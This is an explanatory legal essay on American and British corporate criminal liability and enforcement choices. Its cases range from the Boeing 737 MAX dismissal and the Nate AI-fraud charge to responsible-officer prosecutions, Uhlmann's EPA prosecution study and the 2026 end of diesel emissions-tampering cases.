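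O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he thought the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but believed he had no authority to reject it. Some of the families then asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene. On 31 March, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that prosecutors had met their duty to confer with the families by holding a video call. The court added that the law on victims' rights did not let it review whether the dismissal served the public. *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reports that in April the families asked the full court to take up the case. Prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

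### Claims about artificial intelligence

Technology companies raise money by describing products that do not fully work yet, and most of their enthusiastic claims are legal. The model jury instruction on theft by deception from the New Jersey Courts excludes "puffing or exaggeration" that is unlikely to deceive ordinary people in the intended audience. A forecast that turns out to be wrong is also not automatically fraud, for the same reason that a broken promise is not.

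| What a founder tells investors | Kind of claim | When it could be fraud |
|---|---|---|
| "We are reinventing shopping" | Puffery | Almost never, since no investor would rely on it |
| "Our AI will handle 90% of orders by next year" | Forecast | If the founder does not believe it |
| "Our AI handles 90% of orders today" | Statement of fact | If the founder knows it is untrue and it matters to investors |

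In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, over claims about its AI. The app let people buy from online shops with one tap, and Saniger allegedly told investors that AI was completing the purchases. According to Morris (2025), prosecutors put the real rate of automation at "effectively zero percent". They allege that the technology Saniger had bought from another company never became able to complete purchases reliably, and that he hired hundreds of overseas contractors to do the work by hand.

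Saniger also told investors that Nate did not use simple automated scripts, which he called "dumb bots". The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that he had his engineers build such bots in autumn 2021, before the holiday shopping season. He raised more than $40 million. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. In December 2025 he pleaded not guilty, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

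If prosecutors can prove these facts, they have a much easier case than the government had against Countrywide. The alleged claims were about what the software was already doing, so jurors could compare what Saniger told investors on a given date with the company's own figures for that date. They would not have to decide whether he sincerely hoped to automate the app one day. Prosecutors also have evidence of concealment. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation and told employees that the rates were a "trade secret", according to Payment Expert (2025). Companies often have good reasons to keep such figures from competitors, so a jury would have to decide whether he was hiding them from competitors or from his own investors.

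The defence could argue that investors expected people to do much of the work while the system improved, or that he was describing what the product would become. The exact wording of each pitch will therefore matter a great deal. After *Kousisis*, it is no defence that the investors received real shares in a real company.

Materiality also depends on who heard the claim. A shopper who ordered trainers through the app and received them probably did not care whether a person or a machine had filled in the form. An investor would care a lot, because software can process an extra order for almost nothing, while every order a contractor completes costs wages.

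A founder could mislead investors without saying anything false. Suppose an app uses AI to read product pages while contractors do everything else. "Our app uses AI on every order" would be true, but it would suggest far more automation than exists. Thompson's defence would fail here because securities law covers misleading omissions.

The same distinctions apply to a developer's claims about the safety of its systems. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, but "We tested this model for its ability to help build weapons before releasing it" is a statement of fact that the company's records can confirm or disprove, whether it appears in an investor pitch, a government contract or a legally required safety report.

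## Who is charged, the company or its managers?

Prosecutors can often prove from a company's records that one of its statements was false, but not that any particular person knew it was. American courts have eased this problem by treating an employee's crime as the company's own. Under some laws, they also convict managers for violations that the managers neither committed nor knew about. In many cases, prosecutors can therefore charge the company, the people who run it, or both.

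### An employee's crime becomes the company's

In the spring of 1904 the New York Central railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, and federal law forbade it to charge less. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to refund five cents of that, because a sugar dealer in Detroit might otherwise have shipped by water. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The judge fined Pomeroy $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

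The railroad argued that it could not commit a crime, since its directors and stockholders had not authorised one and had no power to do so, and that a fine would punish innocent stockholders. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Civil courts already made employers pay for harm that employees caused in the course of their work, under a rule called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). The justices went "only a step farther" and applied the rule to a crime. They noted that the laws against refunds had failed while prosecutors could punish only individuals, because the railroads kept the benefit.

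Congress had written this form of liability into the railroad statute, but federal courts have since applied it to federal crimes generally. A company is guilty if an employee commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A salesman who bribes a customer to earn a commission meets that test, because the company also gains a sale. But in 1962 the Fifth Circuit reversed convictions of Standard Oil of Texas because the employees who helped disguise illegally produced oil were serving an outsider rather than their employer.

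A company usually cannot defend itself by showing that it had forbidden the crime. Hotels and restaurants in Portland, Oregon, once agreed to favour suppliers who helped pay to attract conventions to the city. Managers at the Hilton twice told the hotel's purchasing agent not to take part, but he threatened a supplier anyway, out of what he called personal pique. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's conviction under antitrust law. It reasoned that in a large company it is hard to identify the individuals responsible, and that convicting them does little to deter violations that make money for the employer.

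So if a technician at the plating factory invents a zinc figure to avoid a shutdown, the company is guilty too, even if its handbook forbids false reports. The rule is harsh on companies that train and supervise their staff well. Its defenders answer that prosecutors can consider those efforts when deciding whether to charge, and judges can consider them when setting the fine.

### When no single employee knows enough

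Respondeat superior is easy to apply when one employee has the guilty mind, but in a large company, several employees may each know only part of what would make the conduct criminal.

In the early 1980s James McDonough regularly withdrew cash from a Boston branch of the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions he handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount to the government, and this bank filed nothing until a grand jury sent it a subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers whom prosecutors had charged with helping.

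In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would make poor internal communication a crime. Bownes (1987) approved the instruction for the First Circuit, reasoning that large companies divide their work into small pieces and should not escape liability because no one employee put the pieces together.

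The crime also required willfulness, so adding up scattered knowledge was not enough to convict, though lawyers often cite the case as if it were. Jurors could find willfulness only if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. They could consider how the bank trained staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. On the evidence, the jury could probably have convicted the bank without combining what different employees knew. One teller testified that head teller Patricia Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

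Other courts have refused to combine employees' states of mind, mostly in civil fraud cases. In 2004 the Fifth Circuit held that in securities fraud cases, judges should look at what the officials who made or approved the statement knew, not at everything the staff knew. The D.C. Circuit ruled similarly in 2010 under the False Claims Act, after jurors found that a contractor, SAIC, had billed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while hiding conflicts of interest. The court threw out the verdict because the trial judge's instructions would have let jurors hold the company liable even if no employee knew, or recklessly ignored, that the claims were false. In a 1990 criminal case, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania took a middle position, ruling that employees' knowledge can be added together but their intent cannot. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

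Suppose the plating company's maintenance crew finds in June that a corroded valve lets some water bypass the filter. The crew logs the fault in its repair system and schedules a fix for September. In July a compliance officer in another city, who has no access to the repair system, signs a quarterly statement that all discharged water was filtered.

Prosecutors can charge the company with a knowing discharge because the crew chief knows that untreated water is leaving the plant, and the chief's knowledge counts as the company's. The false statement is harder to attribute to the company, because the officer who signed it believed it and the crew never saw it.

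| What happened before the signature | If the court adds up knowledge | If one person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the officer about the valve | The company knew the statement was false, but prosecutors must also prove willfulness | The company did not knowingly lie |
| The crew chief emailed the officer, who signed anyway | Guilty through the officer | Guilty through the officer |
| The plant manager told the crew to keep the fault from the officer | Guilty through the manager | Guilty through the manager |

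The last row follows from a federal statute that treats anyone who willfully causes another person to commit a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves. The disagreement between the courts therefore matters only when nobody told the officer. Even then, prosecutors need more than the repair log. They might show flagrant indifference with evidence that an auditor had warned the company a year earlier that its compliance staff never saw repair records, and that executives had rejected a cheap fix. If the two systems had only failed to exchange data for a week after a software update, the breach would look like an accident.

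The D.C. Circuit's approach fits crimes of lying better, because a lie requires someone who knows the truth. But it gives companies a reason to keep bad news from the people who sign their statements. The First Circuit's approach guards against that, and it protects companies that were merely disorganised by separately requiring willfulness.

### Convicting a manager who did not know

Prosecutors can charge a manager with violating food and drug law without having to show that the manager knew of the violation. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below the required strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the judge fined him $500 on each of three counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Frankfurter (1943)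 wrote for the majority that the law puts the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He declined to define which employees stand in that relation, leaving the decision to prosecutors, judges and juries.

The Court explained the rule more fully in the case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and when they returned in March 1972 they still found contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive than they were doing. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and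 the judge fined him $50 on each.

*United States v. Park* (Burger, 1975) held that to convict a manager, prosecutors must prove that the manager had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so. A job title is not enough, but the manager need not have taken part in the violation or known about it. This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, imposes a duty to look for violations and to set up systems that prevent them.

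A manager can argue that he or she was "powerless" to prevent the violation. The manager must produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the manager had the power to prevent it. The defence rarely works. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit rejected it for the head of a Hawaiian food company after birds kept getting into its warehouse. He had ordered a wire cage to protect the food, but it was unfinished when inspectors came, and he could have ordered it sooner.

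Park's mistake was to rely on the same system after it had failed in Philadelphia. Apart from the vice president in charge of the Baltimore division, the same people were responsible for sanitation in both places. The conviction would be harder to defend if Park had received no warning. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, read the majority's standard as negligence and thought the trial judge had not explained it to the jury.

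### Prison for the egg producers

This doctrine was easy to accept when fines were small. The case of Jack DeCoster and his son Peter tested its limits. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella from its eggs. Tests of the hens and barns had been positive for salmonella since 2006, but the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. Inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building. Employees had also bribed a federal inspector and falsified records.

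Quality Egg pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanour. The DeCosters each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated when the company shipped them. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one, but each judge reasoned differently about the law. Murphy (2016), in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, reasoned that a short sentence for a misdemeanour is light enough that due process does not require a guilty mind. She also found that the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because of that negligence. He thought that imprisoning managers purely for a subordinate's violation would raise serious constitutional doubts. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, wrote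 that no precedent supported prison without some guilty mind, and pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison.

The decision is therefore weak authority for imprisoning a manager who took reasonable care. It also gives little guidance on repeat offenders. Under food and drug law, a second conviction is a felony carrying up to three years in prison, and Murphy's reasoning depended on the DeCosters' not being felons. In 1985 the Sixth Circuit held that a felony with a two-year maximum was too severe for a crime that required no guilty mind. Prosecutors nevertheless have more freedom than they used to. According to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, a law firm's note, the FDA's procedures manual no longer requires an executive to have known of the violation and taken part in it before the agency seeks a prosecution.

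### Managers under environmental law

The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act list "any responsible corporate officer" among those prosecutors can charge, but RCRA, the hazardous waste law, does not.

Prosecutors must still prove that these officers had the mental state each crime requires. In 1998 the Ninth Circuit upheld the felony convictions of Thomas Iverson, the founder of a chemical company in Washington state whose employees had emptied waste water into the sewers. The court held that an officer with authority to stop a discharge is responsible for it, even if the company never gave him that duty. But jurors also had to find that Iverson knew about the discharges. In practice, the doctrine means that prosecutors do not have to prove that the manager ordered the violation.

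Negligent violations expose managers to more risk. James Ming Hong controlled a waste-water company in Virginia but avoided any official title. A judge convicted him of 13 negligent violations of the Clean Water Act, for which prosecutors had to prove only ordinary carelessness. He could be sentenced to three years in prison because each violation was a separate misdemeanour. The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence in 2001, holding that a person's actual control over a company matters more than his title. Hong's sentence was 12 times as long as each DeCoster's.

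Under RCRA, the First Circuit required stricter proof of knowledge in 1991. The president of a waste company had been told of earlier illegal shipments, and the trial judge let jurors treat those warnings, together with his position, as proof that he knew about the charged shipment. The appeals court overturned his conviction because, when a crime requires knowledge, prosecutors must prove actual knowledge or willful blindness. Jurors could still consider the earlier warnings as evidence of either.

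### The British rules

It used to be much harder to convict a company of a crime that needs a guilty mind in England than in the United States. The offender had to be the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice meant someone on the board. The leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass*, began when a supermarket charged full price for washing powder it had advertised at a discount. In 1971 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the branch manager's carelessness was not Tesco's, because he was too junior to count as the company.

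The test made large companies the hardest to convict. In 2018 judges refused to let prosecutors pursue Barclays over its fundraising in the 2008 financial crisis. According to *Beyond the Directing Mind*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, the judges held that the executives involved had no authority to act independently of the board. Prosecutors also failed to convict any of the four executives they charged. In a small firm where the owner makes every decision, the same conduct could have led to convictions of both the company and its owner.

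Parliament has since replaced the test in stages. From December 2023 a company was guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within actual or apparent authority. Since September 2025 prosecutors have also been able to charge large organisations with failing to prevent fraud. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the senior manager rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. The old test still applies to earlier conduct.

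A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), another law firm's guide, suggests this could include regional managers and heads of personnel, whatever their titles. Suppose an employee of a plating company with 30 plants falsifies a zinc report to protect the company's permit.

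| Who falsified the report | United States | England, directing mind test | United Kingdom since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory technician | Company guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The manager of one plant | Company guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| The director in charge of all 30 plants | Company guilty | Uncertain | Company guilty |

The American rule covers far more employees, but the British rule applies even if the manager did not intend to benefit the company, as Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. A finance director who steals from the company could, in theory, make the company guilty of that theft. A good compliance programme is no defence under either rule.

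Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, objected that the rule could in theory expose companies to conviction for managers' crimes as remote from business as murder, rape and bigamy. The risk is smaller than this, because the manager must be acting within the authority of the job and a company can be guilty only of an offence punishable with a fine, which excludes murder (Crown Prosecution Service, *Corporate Prosecutions*). The extension is likely to matter more for crimes such as computer misuse, which the law firm Willkie lists among those now covered. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by July 2026, so nobody knows how far down a large company's hierarchy judges will treat managers as senior.

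Many British pollution offences require no guilty mind, so courts could already convict a company for an employee's act. Prosecutors can also charge directors and managers if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Liability for neglect resembles the American doctrine, but prosecutors must prove a failure of care. In 2025 Parliament applied this form of liability to executives of water companies that obstruct pollution investigators, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

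### Does a company's conviction let its managers escape?

PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter after the fire in Paradise, and prosecutors charged no executives. Critics say cases like this fail to deter, because shareholders pay the fine, as the New York Central complained in 1909, while the people who cut the inspections keep their salaries and stay out of prison. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied federal deals from 2001 to 2014 in which companies avoided conviction, and found that prosecutors had charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of the cases. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers that charging a company should not be a substitute for charging the individuals at fault.

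Prosecutors reply that they often cannot prove what any one person knew. Trial results support them. Jurors acquitted the head tellers in Boston, the Boeing employee charged with fraud over the 737 MAX and the BP supervisor who went to trial over *Deepwater Horizon*. In a large company, one department sets the budget, another schedules inspections and a third writes the reports, and the people in each can honestly say they relied on the others. If prosecutors could charge only individuals, many serious violations would lead to no conviction.

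Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, adds that convicting a company does hurt people, because shareholders lose money and officers' careers and reputations suffer. He also notes that the American and British rules both require a human offender, which an AI system is not. His point about careers is weaker when cases take years. Volkswagen's engineers began designing their diesel engine in 2006, but the company did not plead guilty until 2017, by which time a manager could have retired.

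The critics are right that, when documents show who made the decision, fining only the company spares someone a jury could have convicted. When the documents don't show this, prosecutors who charge an individual anyway tend to charge whoever was nearest to the accident. The two BP employees who faced charges over the blowout itself were supervisors on the rig, not the executives who had set its schedule and budget. Responsible corporate officer liability can reach more senior managers, but few statutes allow it without proof of knowledge or negligence, and courts tolerate it partly because the sentences are short.

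Congress also reaches senior people by making them certify reports. Since 2002 the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company have had to certify its financial reports, and a willfully false certificate carries up to 20 years in prison. The EPA's permit rules contain a milder version. Whoever signs the plating factory's discharge reports must certify, under penalty of law, that the statement is based on inquiries of the people who run the system or gathered the data. If the compliance officer signed in July without asking anyone, the officer knowingly made a false certification, even without knowing about the valve.

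## How do officials choose between civil and criminal cases?

When a compliance officer signs a false certificate, the law lets the government respond with a warning letter, a penalty order, a civil suit or a felony charge. The outcome depends on a series of officials in different offices, and most violations never reach a prosecutor.

### From inspection to charge

Suppose a state inspector samples the water at the plating factory's pipe in May and finds far more zinc than the factory reported in April. The inspector's office can order a repair or propose a penalty, and the matter usually ends there. But the mismatch suggests the factory lied, so the inspector might also alert criminal investigators.

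Each of the EPA's ten regions has a protocol for what its civil staff should share with criminal investigators. Uhlmann, the former head of the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section, doubts that the regions apply these protocols consistently. Defence lawyers have long complained that what happens to a company can depend on whether a civil inspector or a criminal investigator hears about the violation first, or on whether its managers have quarrelled with the regulator.

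The EPA's criminal investigators interview employees, collect records and, with a judge's warrant, search premises. In 2017 the agency had fewer than 200 of them, while the FBI had more than 10,000 agents. The EPA's investigators cannot charge anyone, so if they think the evidence is strong enough, the agency refers the case to the Justice Department.

A federal prosecutor then decides whether to seek charges. Most of these prosecutors work in the 93 U.S. Attorneys' offices, and some work in the Environmental Crimes Section in Washington. Until 1994, local offices needed Washington's approval to bring environmental charges, and the resulting disputes led to three congressional investigations into possible political interference. Prosecutors can decline a case because the evidence of knowledge is weak, because a jury may not think the conduct deserves punishment, or because a civil penalty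 seems enough. They do not have to explain the decision publicly, and courts almost never review it. If they want a felony charge, they take the case to a grand jury.

Few EPA cases lead to prosecution. In 2010, the agency carried out about 21,000 inspections and evaluations and issued 1,802 final penalty orders. The Justice Department filed 172 civil suits on its behalf, and prosecutors charged 157 defendants in pollution cases that the agency had investigated. Cases take years, so these figures do not follow the same violations from one stage to the next, but they give a fair idea of the proportions.

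### What the prosecuted cases have in common

In *Environmental Crime Comes of Age* (2009), Uhlmann proposed that prosecutors should reserve criminal charges for violations with at least one of four aggravating factors: significant harm, deception, operating outside the regulatory system, or repetition. He had approved charges at the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section for seven years and believed that prosecutors already worked roughly this way, but he had no data to prove it. So he and 120 University of Michigan students studied the 864 defendants charged between 2005 and 2010 in federal pollution cases that the EPA had investigated.

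The students worked from indictments, plea agreements and judgments. At least three students assessed each defendant, and they had to cite the court record to explain each decision about a factor. Supervisors then reviewed every case twice.

| Factor | What the students counted | Share of defendants | At the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant harm | Death or serious injury, dead animals, an evacuation or emergency response, a clean-up costing over $100,000, an endangerment charge, or similar harm | 17% | No, unless the zinc killed fish |
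| Deception | Trickery in committing the violation, false reports or records, or a cover-up | 63% | Yes, from the false figure in April |
| Operating outside the system | Making no effort to comply, usually by having no permit | 33% | No, the factory has a permit and files reports |
| Repetition | Violations lasting more than one day | 79% | Yes, from January |

At least one factor was present for 828 defendants (96%), and two or more were present for 74%. Uhlmann's preliminary update, which extended the study to 1,527 defendants charged up to 2014, found at least one factor for 94%. In the final figures, which he published in 2019, the share was 98%.

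Only 17 of the original 864 defendants had caused a death or serious injury, while 545 had deceived someone. Prosecutors used the general criminal code, with its laws on conspiracy, false statements and obstruction, more often than any environmental statute. Uhlmann says this is partly because judges know those laws better and partly because the code allows longer sentences for false statements.

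These figures describe only people whom prosecutors charged. Uhlmann had nothing to compare them with, because declined cases are secret and civil complaints rarely reveal whether a violator lied or caused harm. If 790 of 1,000 violators broke the rules for more than a day, and prosecutors charged 100 of the 1,000 at random, a study of those charged would find repetition in about 79% of cases, as Uhlmann's did, even though repetition had no influence on who was charged. Uhlmann expects that harm and repetition are common in civil cases too. He is more confident about deception, which in his experience usually gets a case referred to criminal investigators.

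The standard for repetition was also low, since a two-day leak met it. If repetition is not counted, the share of defendants with at least one factor falls from 96% to 88%, which is still high. Another weakness is that the students relied mainly on documents that prosecutors wrote or negotiated, and prosecutors have good reason to present a defendant's conduct as aggravated.

An earlier study by Jeremy Firestone, which Uhlmann describes, did compare criminal, civil and administrative enforcement, using a sample of 325 cases that the EPA brought between 1990 and 1997. Firestone concluded that the agency chose between them mostly to limit environmental harm, with little sign of political motives. But small companies appeared to face a greater risk of criminal enforcement than the largest corporations.

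Given these factors, officials would probably treat the plating factory differently from month to month. The discharge in January and February lasted more than a day, so the students would have counted it as repeated, but nobody knew about it and a civil penalty is likely. In late March, the manager read the laboratory's results and kept the plant running. That is a felony if the prosecutor can prove it, but repetition would still be the only factor. This was true of only 67 of the 864 defendants, which suggests that prosecutors seldom charge such cases. The false figure in April adds deception. Of the 545 defendants who deceived someone, 452 had also committed repeated violations, so by then the factory would look like a typical criminal case.

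### Do too many violations count as crimes?

Uhlmann was partly answering critics of overcriminalisation, or making too much conduct a crime. They argue that environmental rules are too complex for ordinary businesses to follow, that prosecutors need to prove little about a violator's state of mind, and that the only real protection is therefore the prosecutor's good sense. They often say that throwing an apple core into the Potomac River would be a crime under the Clean Water Act.

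Uhlmann concedes that the statutes are broad and that relying so heavily on prosecutors is uncomfortable in a country governed by law, but he replies that the cases critics fear are rare. In six years, only one defendant faced charges solely over record-keeping. Only 16 defendants, or 1.9%, were charged with filling in wetlands, a type of prosecution politicians often complain about.

Uhlmann also examined the 129 defendants charged with negligent water pollution, the offence a jury convicted Edward Hanousek of. Most had acted deliberately, caused serious harm or lied, and some had pleaded guilty to negligence to avoid a felony. Only 12 were accused of nothing worse than carelessness, and seven of those were charged over a single day. One case involved oil that escaped when a sump pump failed. He thinks prosecutors should be wary of bringing cases like these.

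The data contradict the claim that prosecutors routinely charge innocent mistakes, but they don't show that anything prevents prosecutors from doing so. A small company that receives a letter from a criminal investigator cannot be sure its case will be typical, so it may accept a harsh civil settlement to end the threat of prosecution. Nobody knows how often this happens, because studies of charged defendants don't include these cases.

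Others complain that prosecutors aim at the wrong targets. Asbestos cases, often against small contractors who illegally strip it from buildings, accounted for 106 of the 164 defendants charged under the Clean Air Act. Power plants and refineries, which release far more pollution, usually faced civil suits. Uhlmann attributes this to the rules for large plants, which are harder to interpret and so make it harder to call a violation a crime. This gives some advantage to companies with complicated operations and good lawyers.

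### The 2025 order against regulatory prosecutions

Executive Order 14294, which President Trump signed on 9 May 2025, turned much of the critics' case into federal policy. It requires agencies to list their criminal regulations and describes criminal enforcement of them as "disfavored". Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what a rule requires and choose to break it, causing or risking substantial public harm. The order also says that agencies should consider civil or administrative penalties for strict liability offences, and that prosecution under any regulation missing from an agency's list is "strongly discouraged".

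The order also gives four factors for agencies to weigh before they refer a case to the Justice Department:

1. The harm, or risk of harm, from the offence.
2. What the defendant stood to gain.
3. Whether the defendant had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry.
4. Evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

Most of these factors favor a criminal case against the factory's manager. The manager saved a week's production, runs a plant with a discharge permit, and disguised the excess discharge, which suggests the manager knew it was illegal.

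Uhlmann's factors and the order's factors both include harm but differ on the defendant's state of mind. Most environmental felonies require only knowledge of the facts, and the order does not change that, because a president cannot amend a statute. But it steers officials towards defendants who knew they were breaking the law, a state of mind close to willfulness and harder to prove than the knowledge Congress required. Someone who dumps solvent without knowing that a permit is required can still be guilty, but is now less likely to face charges.

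The order has three limits. It applies only to regulations that carry criminal penalties, so it does not discourage prosecutors from charging crimes that Congress defined directly, such as wire fraud and false statements to the government. It exempts immigration law and any law or regulation related to national security or defence, which should include most export controls. And it gives defendants no rights, so a company cannot get a charge dismissed by showing that an agency ignored the order.

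Agencies had 45 days to publish their referral policies, but the EPA published its policy on 31 July 2025, about five weeks late. The law firm note *EPA Issues New Criminal Prosecution Referral Policy*, from Williams Mullen, describes it as a "general policy" that uses the same four factors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another safety regulator, issued a similar notice, *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement*. In December 2025 the EPA issued instructions for civil cases, *Reinforcing a Compliance First Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (2025), and left guidance on its criminal programme for a separate document. The EPA published its list of criminal offences on 8 May 2026, a day before the deadline.

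*What the New Executive Order on "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations" Means*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, predicted that there might be fewer but more severe environmental prosecutions, aimed at intentional misconduct. *Environment Prosecutions for March 2026*, from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, reports fewer environmental prosecutions than five years earlier. This fits the prediction of fewer prosecutions but does not show that the order is the reason, because the decline began long before it. Uhlmann counted 201 defendants charged in 2011 and 122 in 2014, and the EPA counted 121 in the 2024 fiscal year.

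Party politics had little visible effect on the earlier figures. In the years Uhlmann studied, prosecutors charged an average of 150 defendants a year under George W. Bush and 155 under Barack Obama. But in January 2026, political appointees ended a category of cases.

### The end of the emissions-tampering cases

Modern diesel trucks have equipment that cleans the exhaust and an onboard diagnostic system that checks whether the equipment is working. If it isn't, the system turns on a warning light and may eventually slow the truck to as little as five miles an hour. Some mechanics "delete" the equipment and "tune" the software so that it does not detect the change. Owners get more power, better mileage and fewer breakdowns. The EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups over roughly a decade, adding 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides to the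 air.

Removing the equipment is only a civil violation, but knowingly tampering with a "monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed" is a felony under the Clean Air Act, with a maximum sentence of two years. Prosecutors began applying that provision to the diagnostic software, and E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* reports that these cases were a major priority under the first Trump administration and the Biden administration.

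The test case concerned Tracy Coiteux, who ran a truck repair business in Washington state with her husband Sean. Sean pleaded guilty and admitted directing employees to tamper with hundreds of trucks, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington. Tracy went to trial, and in May 2024 a jury convicted her of conspiracy and 11 counts of tampering. The judge sentenced her to four years of probation and a $10,000 fine, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ, EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA*.

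On appeal, Coiteux argued that the law had never made her conduct a crime. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025), a law firm's article that favours her side, sets out her arguments. Manufacturers must install diagnostic systems, but nobody has a duty to maintain them, so they are not devices "required to be maintained". They also only detect faults in the equipment that controls pollution, and do not measure pollution itself. The criminal provision is in the part of the Act about factories and power plants, while the part about vehicles mentions only civil penalties. Finally, the government had treated tampering as a civil matter for nearly thirty years, so a mechanic could not have expected to be prosecuted.

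Judge Benjamin Settle had already rejected this theory at trial. He reasoned in his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) that the provision covers anyone who tampers with any monitoring device required anywhere in the Act, and that both courts and Congress had described diagnostic systems as monitors. Two other federal trial judges later agreed. The EPA's career lawyers took the same side in an internal memo that CBS News obtained. They pointed to "multiple respects" in which the law requires the systems to be maintained, and argued that Congress wanted vehicles to meet emission limits in everyday use as well as when they left the factory.

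Arnold & Porter adds that it would be odd for Congress to make it a felony to switch off a warning light but only a civil violation to remove the pollution controls behind it. But environmental law often punishes interference with monitoring more heavily than the pollution itself, because regulators depend on accurate information. The firm answers that a factory's monitors report to the government, while a truck's warning light only informs the driver. However, some states must inspect diagnostic systems in areas with poor air, and altered software can deceive those inspectors. Both readings are plausible, and an appeals court would have had a hard decision.

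The Justice Department reversed its position on prosecuting people for disabling emissions controls. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for the offense. That month the interim U.S. attorney in Wyoming dropped a case against another mechanic, Levi Krech, and told Cowboy State Daily that he wanted to save resources for "the most serious, readily provable offenses" (*Wyoming U.S. Attorney Drops Diesel 'Delete' Case*, 2025). On 21 January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors across the country to drop their pending cases of this kind.

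CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that the order could affect more than a dozen criminal cases and over 20 investigations. Adam Gustafson, the senior official in the department's environment division, was the order's main advocate. He had approved some of the indictments, but sources told CBS that Coiteux's argument changed his mind. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer in the division, called the memo "essentially a confession of error", a formal admission that the government should not have won a case. The solicitor general normally decides on such admissions after a rigorous review, and Mergen doubted that this had happened.

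At the government's request, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back on 26 February without ruling on Coiteux's argument about whether the law covers diagnostic systems, according to *United States v. Coiteux et al*, a case file kept by NACDL, a national association of defence lawyers. On 2 March Judge Settle dismissed all 12 counts with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring them again (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order of Dismissal*, 2026). Ten days later a court ended the probation of another company, Rudy's Performance Parts, and cancelled its unpaid fines, according to its law firm, Sidley (2026).

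Civil penalties are still available. The statute sets them at up to $25,000 for a manufacturer or dealer and $2,500 for anyone else, before adjustment for inflation. In June 2026 Trump also told the EPA to clarify what people may do when repairing their own vehicles, but Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) concludes that the resulting guidance adds little to the existing rules.

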